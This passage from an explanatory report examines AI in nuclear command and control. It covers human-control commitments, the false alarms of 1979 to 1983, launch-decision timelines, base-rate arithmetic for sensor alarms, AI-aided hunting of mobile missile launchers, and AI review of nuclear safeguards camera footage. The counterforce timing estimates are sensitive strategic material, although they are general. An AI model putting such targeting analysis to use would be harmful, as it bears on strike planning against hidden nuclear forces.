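| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | US policy that STRATCOM repeated in 2025; no known withdrawal |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding; no known withdrawal |
| Defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | The execution of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in law; no known repeal |
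| Senate committee draft for 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Not law by mid-November |

The draft's prospects are uncertain, and the nuclear ban could fail because of disputes unrelated to it. The authorisation act is one of the few bills that Congress has to pass every year, which makes it a good vehicle for rules on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). But the House passed its own version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Salem, 2026, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*), and the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, dated 17 November 2026, identifies the total defence budget and possible new military action against Iran as the hardest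 disputes.

### When AI shapes what the president believes

Critics object that rules about who decides to launch have little effect on AI that shapes what that person believes. Suppose that, during a crisis, an image program mistakes fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst with 20 seconds to look accepts the label and reports that the enemy is dispersing its missiles. A language model summarises the report and leaves out the program's low confidence score. An adviser tells the president that the enemy may be preparing to attack. When an ambiguous warning arrives an hour later, the president is more inclined to believe it.

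People made every decision in this story. The president would still decide whether to launch, as Biden and Xi agreed, and the Senate's ban would not apply. Even the broader promise in the Nuclear Posture Review might not help, because an analyst was in the loop when the mistake happened. The government does not appear to have defined which actions are "critical to informing" a nuclear decision, and an officer could reasonably think labelling trucks is not one of them.

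Shanahan worries most about errors of this kind. He argues that AI in conventional intelligence systems, including Project Maven, will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, and that leaders may not know it. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks feed into them, so tracing every influence would be hard.

Hidden connections between reports can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose two intelligence reports both suggest that an attack is coming, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if their errors are unrelated, but close to 10% if both rely on the same label from one program. An adviser who doesn't know about the shared source will be far too confident that an attack is coming.

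Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever analysts use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is a sensible minimum, but the requirement would not have exposed the mistake about the trucks unless it also covered image programs. To tell whether reports share a source, the adviser would need to know which program and which data each one relied on.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a more aggressive use, in which AI predicts that an enemy is about to launch a missile and helps find ways to stop it on the ground. The military calls this "left of launch". The article argues that reassurances about a human in the loop have distracted from this danger. A prediction is harder to check than a detection because there is no missile in the air yet for a second sensor to confirm. If the president attacked first because of a false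 prediction, the attack could start a war.

#### Would better-sorted information give leaders more time?

Supporters argue that AI could make human control more meaningful. Mineiro's case starts from the fact that nobody can slow down an incoming missile. If software identifies it and works out its path faster, more of the remaining time is left for people to think about how to respond. She would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3, except to release nuclear weapons automatically "with humans not on the loop". (She told the audience that she was probably exaggerating a little for the debate. Taken literally, her exception would permit an automatic launch that a person could veto, which goes further than any of the official commitments.)

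Scharre, her opponent, replied that AI is far too unreliable for decisions in which a single failure could be catastrophic. He cited the Patriot crews of 2003, who were formally in control of a system they did not understand. He also argued that AI performs badly in situations missing from its training data, and that there are no data on nuclear war. A system could therefore work well for years in peacetime, earn people's trust and then fail in the first real crisis.

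The lack of data is a bigger problem for some stages than for others. Militaries have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so developers can use real examples to teach a program what a rocket looks like to a satellite. But no examples exist of a leader deciding to start a nuclear war against the United States. Scharre's argument is therefore much stronger against AI that judges an enemy's intentions than against AI that identifies a missile. People have no experience of nuclear war either, but he thinks they adapt to new situations better than AI does.

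Scharre and Mineiro agreed on more than the debate format suggests. Scharre accepted using AI to design computer chips, and distinguished tools that take part in nuclear decisions from those that only support the wider nuclear enterprise. Mineiro wanted AI to give human decision-makers more time. They disagreed mainly about whether people can rely on information sorted by AI enough to use that time for thinking, or will have to spend it checking the software's work.

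Experiments could help settle which parts of nuclear decision-making people could share with AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and having teams attack the system to see how the software and its users respond. Such tests could turn a general promise into specific safeguards, which the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for. Testers could give one group of officers AI summaries and another the ordinary displays, insert the same false report into both, and record how many officers noticed it and how many minutes they had left when they did.

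## Is there time to check a machine's warning of nuclear attack?

A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and only part of that time is available for checking the warning. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American land-based missiles who became a specialist on nuclear disarmament at Princeton, gives a minute-by-minute timeline of that half hour. The timeline is his own estimate, not an official schedule. He assumes that the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before Russian warheads can destroy them, which planners call launch on warning or launch under attack.

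| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Officials get the president and advisers on the line |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
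| 17–22 | The president gives the order, and crews receive and authenticate it |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has seven minutes to deliberate, but the radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, which leaves two minutes to decide after confirmation. This may be why published estimates differ so much. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options, while Blair himself, in The Japan Times (2017), estimated no more than ten.

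The warning teams have three minutes between the first detection and their first report. They can keep checking while officials make the phone calls, so a check that starts at minute 1 and ends by minute 9 delays nobody. If it ends at minute 14, the president has three minutes to use the result. If it ends after minute 17, it comes too late to affect the decision.

A submarine close to the coast leaves much less time. In the late 1960s, US sensors could give three to seven minutes' warning of a missile launched from such a submarine, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). On Blair's timeline, the president would not yet have received the briefing by then. Soviet leaders faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when the United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. These could hit the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according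 to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main American safeguard against false warnings is to look for the same missile in two different ways. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes this method, which the military calls dual phenomenology. Satellites look for heat, and ground radars then look for a solid object in flight.

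This works because different things cause false alarms in the two sensors. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a rocket engine to a satellite, but a radar would find nothing to track. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack. If there had been an infrared satellite, it would have detected no launch.

Checking a satellite warning with radar takes time, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. On Blair's timeline, the radars confirm the attack at least nine minutes after the satellites first detect it.

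Operators also have to make the satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so the satellites pick up many other things. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers at the main command posts held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every four days. (They held another 3,703 for routine matters.) Only four cases led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officers had never called the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

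### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In one of the four cases, a working radar mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile. Early on 3 October 1979, the radar, on the west coast, reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, describes the conference call that followed. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom recalled listening to NORAD repeat that it had high confidence while he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

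On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack written for a test got into NORAD's live warning system, and screens at several command posts showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The sensors were working properly, and some officers also received data straight from them. Within 60 seconds, those at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display.

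Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD made its assessment after eight minutes. On Blair's timeline, either would have been just in time for the president's briefing. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

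(Practice material can also escape in the other direction. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one.)

The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted much longer. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC nevertheless sent its bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes, as a precaution. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, false numbers also appeared at the Pentagon, including 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

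Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. Staff gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. But the threat conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. By then, a real missile from Russia would have landed. People can take much longer to settle a question formally than to work out the probable answer.

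The investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. After 3 June, engineers added software to catch the error, but it failed to detect it when it recurred on 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again, and that alert lasted 17 minutes.

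Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one of these alarms Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of a Soviet attack. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he waited for confirmation before calling him. He was a minute from calling when Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The date is uncertain. The National Security Archive placed the episode in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of SAC's alarm.

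### Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on the night shift when the satellite system's computers falsely reported five American missiles, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Relations with the United States were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL.

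Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because he expected a real American attack to use a great many missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and a few minutes later the ground radars showed nothing unusual. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that reflected sunlight triggered the satellites' false alarm and that the incident probably lasted less than ten minutes.

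Petrov had less evidence to work with than the Americans did. In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers could see that the satellite data did not match the computer's display. Until any missiles came within radar range, Petrov could only compare the alarm with his idea of how a nuclear war would start. That idea could have misled him if the enemy had begun with a few missiles aimed at command centres. A program that dismissed small attacks would have the same weakness.

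#### How reassuring is this record?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognised that the computers' data was false. Brown told Carter that he had confidence in the safeguards but considered the situation "very serious". But the political scientist Scott Sagan, in an argument summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that nervous officials might have launched bombers or done something worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

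The record is also biased towards success, since a single failure could have caused a nuclear war. Staff were good at recognising bad data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater questioned whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. On 3 June, warning of an attack that began ten minutes after the first false display would have reached staff who had already decided that their screens were wrong.

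Later repairs did not end the problem. GAO, Congress's auditor, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD could have prevented the errors of November 1979 and June 1980. But radars could misread objects again, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In 1985, GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Even a good sensor can give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough, for the same reason that most detections in a search for missile sites are false. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

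Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have about a 1% chance of being real.

A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would also detect 98 of the 99 attacks but would repeat only one of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors raise an alarm, there is about a 99% chance that the attack is real.

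Finally, suppose one AI processes the data from both sensors, and a fault in the AI makes the second sensor's result repeat half of the first one's false alarms. There are still 98 real attacks, but now 5,000 false alarms.

| What raises the alarm | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
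| Two sensors with a shared AI | 98 | 5,000 | About 2% |

In the last case, the president would hear that two kinds of sensor had confirmed the attack, although the second had added almost nothing. Even if the second sensor repeated only one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms, the chance that a double alarm was real would fall from 99% to about 50%.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how shared processing can cause this. In November 1979, one simulated attack put several kinds of false missiles on NORAD's display. Officers could tell that the attack was false because some data reached them without passing through the faulty system. But SAC and the Pentagon received only the satellite data and some of the radar data directly. NORAD relayed the data from the radars that watched for land-based missiles.

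Keeping the processing separate also has a disadvantage. In 1986 GAO found that NORAD and the other command posts processed warning data differently, and warned that differing assessments could cause momentary confusion. Even brief confusion is a problem when a decision has to be made within minutes. But differing displays were one of the clues that exposed the false alarm of 3 June 1980. If the command posts shared one AI, they would disagree less often, but they would also be more likely to all make the same mistake.

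The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raises the estimated daily chance of an attack from one in a million to one in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor is about 91% likely to be real. A false alarm is therefore most convincing in a crisis. An earlier AI error, such as mislabelling fuel trucks as missile launchers, could also make a false alarm more convincing by making an attack seem more likely.

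The example also understates how often sensors give false alarms. It assumes one in 10,000 days, or one every 27 years, but the United States had four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, and none of them concerned an actual attack. Nobody knows the daily chance of a nuclear attack either, so the percentages are useful for comparing designs, but an officer cannot use them to judge how likely an actual alarm is to signal an attack.

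### Could AI add minutes?

Sarah Mineiro argued for AI in missile warning because faster software would leave people more time to decide. On Blair's timeline, the most obvious place to save time is the three minutes between the first detection and the first report. If software cut this to one minute and officials started phoning two minutes earlier, the president could have nine minutes instead of seven.

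An extra two minutes would be useful, but the radars can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so even with AI they would confirm the attack no earlier than minute 10. Better analysis of sensor data can also do little to shorten the five minutes spent getting people on the line. Blair notes that some advisers fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would save any time once people had checked its output. They argue that checking would be needed because high average accuracy does not show whether a particular alarm is correct, AI can make errors that a person would easily avoid, and it is often unclear why a program gave the answer it did. Their objection is strong if the checking has to come before the first report, since a two-minute check would use up the two minutes saved, but weaker if analysts can check while officials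 make the phone calls.

#### No nuclear war to learn from

Paul Scharre objects that AI has no data on nuclear war to learn from. In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he points out that even with abundant data from real roads, some self-driving cars have driven into parked cars, fire trucks and concrete barriers.

Recordings of missile tests partly answer the objection, but they don't include hundreds of missiles rising together while an enemy jams the radars. Developers would have to simulate that, and the false alarm of November 1979 came from a simulated attack. It might have closely matched the simulations used to train a program. To detect the mistake, the program would have had to compare the display with data from the satellites and radars, as the officers did.

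Scharre also thinks that people adapt to new situations better than AI, which fits what happened in 1979, 1980 and 1983. But he fears that years of correct warnings would make people trust the system too much. The officers of 1980 had little chance to become complacent, because their system gave so many false indications. An AI that removed most of these would make daily work easier, but staff would get less practice at recognising them.

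#### Outputs that people have time to check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists. Presenters worried more about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision that nobody can check than about outputs that people can check without time pressure. Predicting when a radar will need repairs clearly belongs in the safer group.

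It is harder to judge how well people can check a missile warning, because they are under great time pressure but can still compare the warning with other data. Participants considered early warning fairly low-risk when it used older, rule-based software to combine data, but they became more worried when they discussed generative AI. This seems sensible, because errors in rule-based software are easier to trace, and a language model's summary might replace the data an officer needs to check the warning.

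Some participants also feared that AI would leave leaders less time, because faster analysis could encourage faster decisions. The workshop called for more psychological research on how people react to the way information is presented, with and without AI.

AI may be more useful for finding faults in the warning system than for judging whether there is an attack. After June 1980, NORAD added software that traced each message and checked it against the original data, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. Software like this can learn from the many examples of computer faults, and it works in seconds. The failed repair of 6 June shows that such software can miss a fault, so officers would still need to see the sensor data for themselves.

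### Ways to gain time without AI

The president faces a deadline at minute 17 because an enemy can destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. If he is willing to lose some of them, he does not have to meet it. The Congressional Research Service (2018) points out that he could delay a response because bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive an attack.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) proposes a formal version of this, called "decide under attack", out of concern that time pressure could lead a president to fail to respond to a real attack or to respond to a false one. In the version described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the president would choose to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set hour. If no warheads arrived, he would presumably cancel the order, which should be possible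 because his communications would still be intact after a false alarm.

The strongest argument against waiting is that a real attack might destroy ground sensors and command posts. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could quickly destroy many of them, and saw great value in using the few minutes before that happened. An enemy might also be more tempted to attack if it thought it could kill the president before he gave an order. To make waiting credible, the United States would need communications that survive the first strike and a clear line of succession.

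The Japan Times reported in 2017 that some strategists wanted to scrap the land-based missiles. A less drastic proposal is to take them off high alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes of a false warning. Either change would remove the option of firing them on warning. Critics of that option want this, but its supporters would see it as a loss. Even in Blair's prompt response, US submarines do not start firing until minute 35, several minutes after the first Russian warheads explode.

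In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a different solution, called Perimeter. If atomic bombs were exploding and the leaders could not be reached, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit the launch order to missiles in their silos. In principle, this would let leaders wait, because killing them would not prevent retaliation. But it would leave the final decision to those officers, who would be cut off from everyone else and relying on a largely automatic system.

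Smaller steps can also give people more time to check a warning. When SAC's crews started their engines in June 1980, they improved the bombers' chances of survival without committing anyone to an attack. After that alarm, SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. The check mattered partly because Soviet officers might have noticed the American alert and raised their own. When journalists asked whether such alerts could set off a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out.

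The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with such changes in procedure before adopting it. On Blair's timeline, faster software might give the president about two more minutes. An order to wait could give him hours, but he might lose the land-based missiles and have to command what was left after an attack.

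## Can analysts working with AI find mobile missiles and verify arms agreements?

A president has only minutes to act on a warning because US land-based missiles sit in silos whose locations an enemy knows. Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe the central pillar of nuclear deterrence as second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. A government that trusts its hidden launchers to survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real, but one that thinks an enemy could find them all has a reason to fire early.

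### Finding a launcher and following it

Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attack without warning would catch them at known locations, as the blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. The launchers become hard to find when Russia and China disperse them in a crisis.

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they also work at night and through cloud. The Cipher Brief, an outlet that covers intelligence, argues that combining the two makes darkness, bad weather and camouflage much less useful as cover, and could let a military track launchers over wide areas.

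Radio traffic can also reveal a mobile launcher's location. A missile in a silo only has to receive the order to fire. The crew of a mobile missile also needs instructions on where, when and how to move, and new aiming data for each new position, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016). Crews have to get all this by radio, because laying cables in advance would reveal the sites. An eavesdropper might learn roughly where a launcher is without being able to read the message.

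AI would compare each new image with the last one and flag vehicles of about the right length and shape. An analyst would then examine each candidate, compare the radar and camera images, check for intercepted radio signals from the same place, and decide whether it was a launcher or a timber lorry. Once a person has confirmed a launcher, software can try to follow it from one image to the next, which is easier than finding it from scratch. But if the launcher drives into a tunnel and three similar trucks come out, a person has to identify the launcher again.

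### How long does a sighting stay useful?

A sighting is useful for a strike only if the launcher is still there when the weapon arrives, so the time between satellite passes often matters most. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), the commercial imaging company Planet had 21 SkySat satellites that could photograph a given place six times a day on average, and it planned to raise this to as many as 30. If the passes were evenly spaced, the gap would shrink from four hours to 48 minutes. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses a more demanding scenario, in which satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and drones help from a distance.

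(Planet's smaller Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day, but each pixel covers four metres. A launcher 20 metres long would be five pixels long, which might be enough to notice a vehicle but not to identify it.)

The table shows how these gaps affect a strike. If a launcher stops at a random moment, a satellite photographs it half a gap later, on average. The other times are assumptions: ten minutes to transmit the image and search it by machine, ten minutes for a person to check the candidate, and 30 minutes for a missile to fly to the target. The last column is based on the assumption that a moving launcher averages 40 kilometres an hour and could go in any direction.

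| Gap between passes | From stopping to impact, with checking | Without checking | Area the launcher could reach between passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 170 minutes | 160 minutes | 80,000 square kilometres |
| 48 minutes | 74 minutes | 64 minutes | 3,200 square kilometres |
| 24 minutes | 62 minutes | 52 minutes | 800 square kilometres |

Governments keep their launchers' movements secret, so the length of a launcher's stops is also an assumption. If it stops for four hours, the missile will usually arrive in time even after a check. If it stops for half an hour, the strike fails with or without a check, because the missile's flight alone takes that long. With a pass every 24 minutes, the check changes the outcome only if the launcher stops for 52 to 62 minutes.

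Skipping the check becomes more tempting as the other steps get faster. With four-hour gaps, the check accounts for 6% of the delay. With 24-minute gaps and a missile that arrives in eight minutes, as the Pershing II could, it accounts for a quarter. The pressure to skip it would be strongest in a crisis, when the launchers have left their garrisons and a commander who believes war is coming knows that each sighting is going out of date.

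Ten minutes per candidate is also optimistic if there are many candidates. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 launchers are hiding among 100,000 large trucks, and a program finds 95% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the trucks. It would produce 1,095 candidates, including 95 launchers. At 1.2 seconds each, the speed of the novices in the Missouri experiment, one person would need 22 minutes to go through them, almost the whole 24 minutes before the next satellite pass. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 450 analysts to finish in time. The Army's AI-assisted search in 2021 took about an hour, during which a satellite on that schedule would have passed over twice.

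But an attacker who skipped the check and fired at all 1,095 candidates would need a warhead for each, and would waste 1,000 of them on ordinary trucks. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and the United States would want to keep many of them in reserve. Conventional weapons are more plentiful, but many of them are slower or have to be launched from much closer to the target. Checking the candidates therefore takes time but saves weapons, and it would not find the five launchers that the program missed.

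### Are launchers becoming easier to find?

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. A summary published by Harvard's Belfer Center compares today's sensors with those of the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can collect many more kinds of signal. But according to the summary, finding mobile forces remains a major challenge.

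Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, describes a similar problem in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). She thinks new sensors and the analysis of very large data sets may expose both mobile missiles and submarines, leaving states unsure whether they could retaliate after a first strike. Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons and to avoid reducing its own arsenal, but Gottemoeller wants nuclear states to manage their shared vulnerability. One of her options is to negotiate ways of keeping their retaliatory forces viable.

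One objection is that AI has too few images to learn from. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, whose argument War on the Rocks summarised, point out that few images of mobile nuclear launchers exist, and that a program would have to distinguish the launchers from huge numbers of commercial trucks. This problem is serious, but perhaps less so than when they wrote, because the Missouri laboratory got useful results from only 94 images of missile sites. However, those sites stay in one place, which makes them much easier to find than launchers on a country's roads.

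Defenders can also respond to better sensors. Pimpale expects satellites and AI to locate most dispersed launchers, but notes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. Radar works through cloud but does not detect launchers inside tunnels. Good decoys would also use up analysts' time, as they would in a search for fixed sites. Fetter and Sankaran expect the new technologies to help both sides, partly by giving states new ways to deceive an enemy.

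An attacker's hardest task is to find every weapon at once. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that even a small chance of one weapon surviving could deter an attack. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are unrelated, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. At 95% per launcher, that chance falls below 1%, and five launchers survive on average. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which takes the danger seriously, adds that the attacker would also have to destroy the enemy's submarines within minutes and prevent a launch on warning.

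#### Iran's launchers and China's

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 is the best recent evidence from a war. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, while later ones contained only tens. That is an impressive result for a conventional war, but in a nuclear war it would have been a disaster for the attacker, because by Israel's own count about 240 launchers survived. Israel had also spent years infiltrating Iran's military and had smuggled in attack drones, so the result shows little about what satellites and AI could do without that help.

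CSIS also modelled a US nuclear strike on China's mobile long-range missiles. Very few would survive if China left them in their peacetime positions. If the force were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. The model takes the chance of detecting each launcher from a 2020 study, so its results can't be used to estimate how much AI would improve detection. CSIS calls it dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this advantage. A strike would use too many warheads if the United States kept half its deployed arsenal for Russia. Aircraft would also have to wait above a search area until a launcher appeared, and the United States could not count on having the control of the air over China that this requires.

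The evidence suggests that a capable military can find many mobile launchers, especially near their bases, but nobody has shown that it could find nearly all of a large force that was trying to hide. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI able to track nuclear forces could set off an arms race if states began to doubt their weapons would survive. That doubt might also lead a state to decide to launch on warning. China had only three early-warning satellites when CSIS published its analysis, so it would have few independent ways to recognise a false alarm.

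### Surveillance cameras in nuclear plants

Treaty verification usually allows far more time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, using inspections and other measures called safeguards. For plutonium in used reactor fuel, it aims to detect the diversion of eight kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, within three months. Spending another hour or day on a check therefore rarely matters.

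The IAEA's main problem is the amount of material to review. In 2021 it had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. At some facilities, inspectors spent several working days reviewing a single month of video (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*). Most of the video shows nothing of interest. Inspectors are looking for events such as an undeclared movement of a cask, the heavy container that holds used fuel.

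For the 2021 study, the researchers labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras in five facilities and trained a neural network to find casks. On 475 test images, the network had a mean average precision of 92.9%. This score combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds, so it is not the share of casks the network found. The researchers picked the test images at random from the same collection as the training images, so the network might do worse on images from cameras that were not in the collection.

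*Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version for Canadian-designed CANDU power plants, where casks carry used fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage. The network analyses images that the cameras send to the IAEA's servers, flags possible fuel movements in the review software and can fill in a report template. An inspector then decides what happened. The researchers report that the network is far more accurate than the usual method, which flags any motion.

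Europe's own inspectorate, Euratom, now uses a similar tool. In one example from the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cut the events that inspectors had to review over six months from 700 to 11. If each event took five minutes, the review would take less than an hour instead of 58 hours.

The tool works partly because its task is narrow. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* that inspectors train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. The software starts with a general vision network and selects the images whose labels would improve the model most. Inspectors label those images, and the software extends the labels to similar ones. A camera on a wall shows the same hall every day, so the model has much less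 to learn than one that searches a continent for trucks.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, developed the tool and says it still spots everything that matters. Its announcement does not give the number of missed events, which is needed to check that claim. Inspectors could estimate the number by reviewing a random sample of the 689 events the tool set aside. If they looked at 100 and found nothing important, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 20 important events remained among all 689. But a state that wanted to cheat might need only one unnoticed cask. Seals and radiation detectors are therefore still important, because they do not depend on the cameras or the software.

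### What people miss in marked images

AI can also help analysts search satellite images for new buildings at a nuclear site, or for changes in traffic that suggest a plant is operating. There is less public evidence of how much time this saves. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* reports that experts at a January 2025 workshop advised the agency to develop its own benchmarks for satellite images. This advice suggests that the agency did not yet have good measurements.

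Experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, show what errors people are likely to make when they use such tools. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked people to decide whether a cluttered image contained a letter T among similar shapes. The task needs no expertise, but it uses the same basic skills as searching a satellite image. In some rounds, a box marked a supposed target. The researchers placed the boxes themselves so they could control how often the "AI" was wrong.

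Without help, people gave the right answer 79% of the time. The boxes improved their scores, even when the simulated AI was right only half the time. But as the AI became more accurate, people noticed fewer of its errors. They found it especially hard to notice targets the AI had failed to mark, because this meant searching the whole image, and they often missed more than half of them.

Expertise may help people cope with AI errors. In a second task, participants looked for the curved cooling towers of power plants in photographs taken by members of the public. Novices did worse with a wrong AI output than with no AI at all, but specialists in nuclear fuel did not. The specialists were a small group from Sandia, so this evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. By contrast, warnings about particular types of AI error had very little effect in a later set of five experiments, *Effects of machine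 learning errors on human decision-making*.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting safeguards software to flag too much rather than too little. This makes sense when inspectors have weeks to check some false alarms. By the same reasoning, the Euratom tool's review list of 11 events may be too short. Reviewing 50 events at five minutes each would take about four hours, which would be worthwhile if it caught even one diversion. Someone hunting mobile launchers would have to risk flagging too little, because every extra candidate delays the strike.

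### Monitoring Russia after New START

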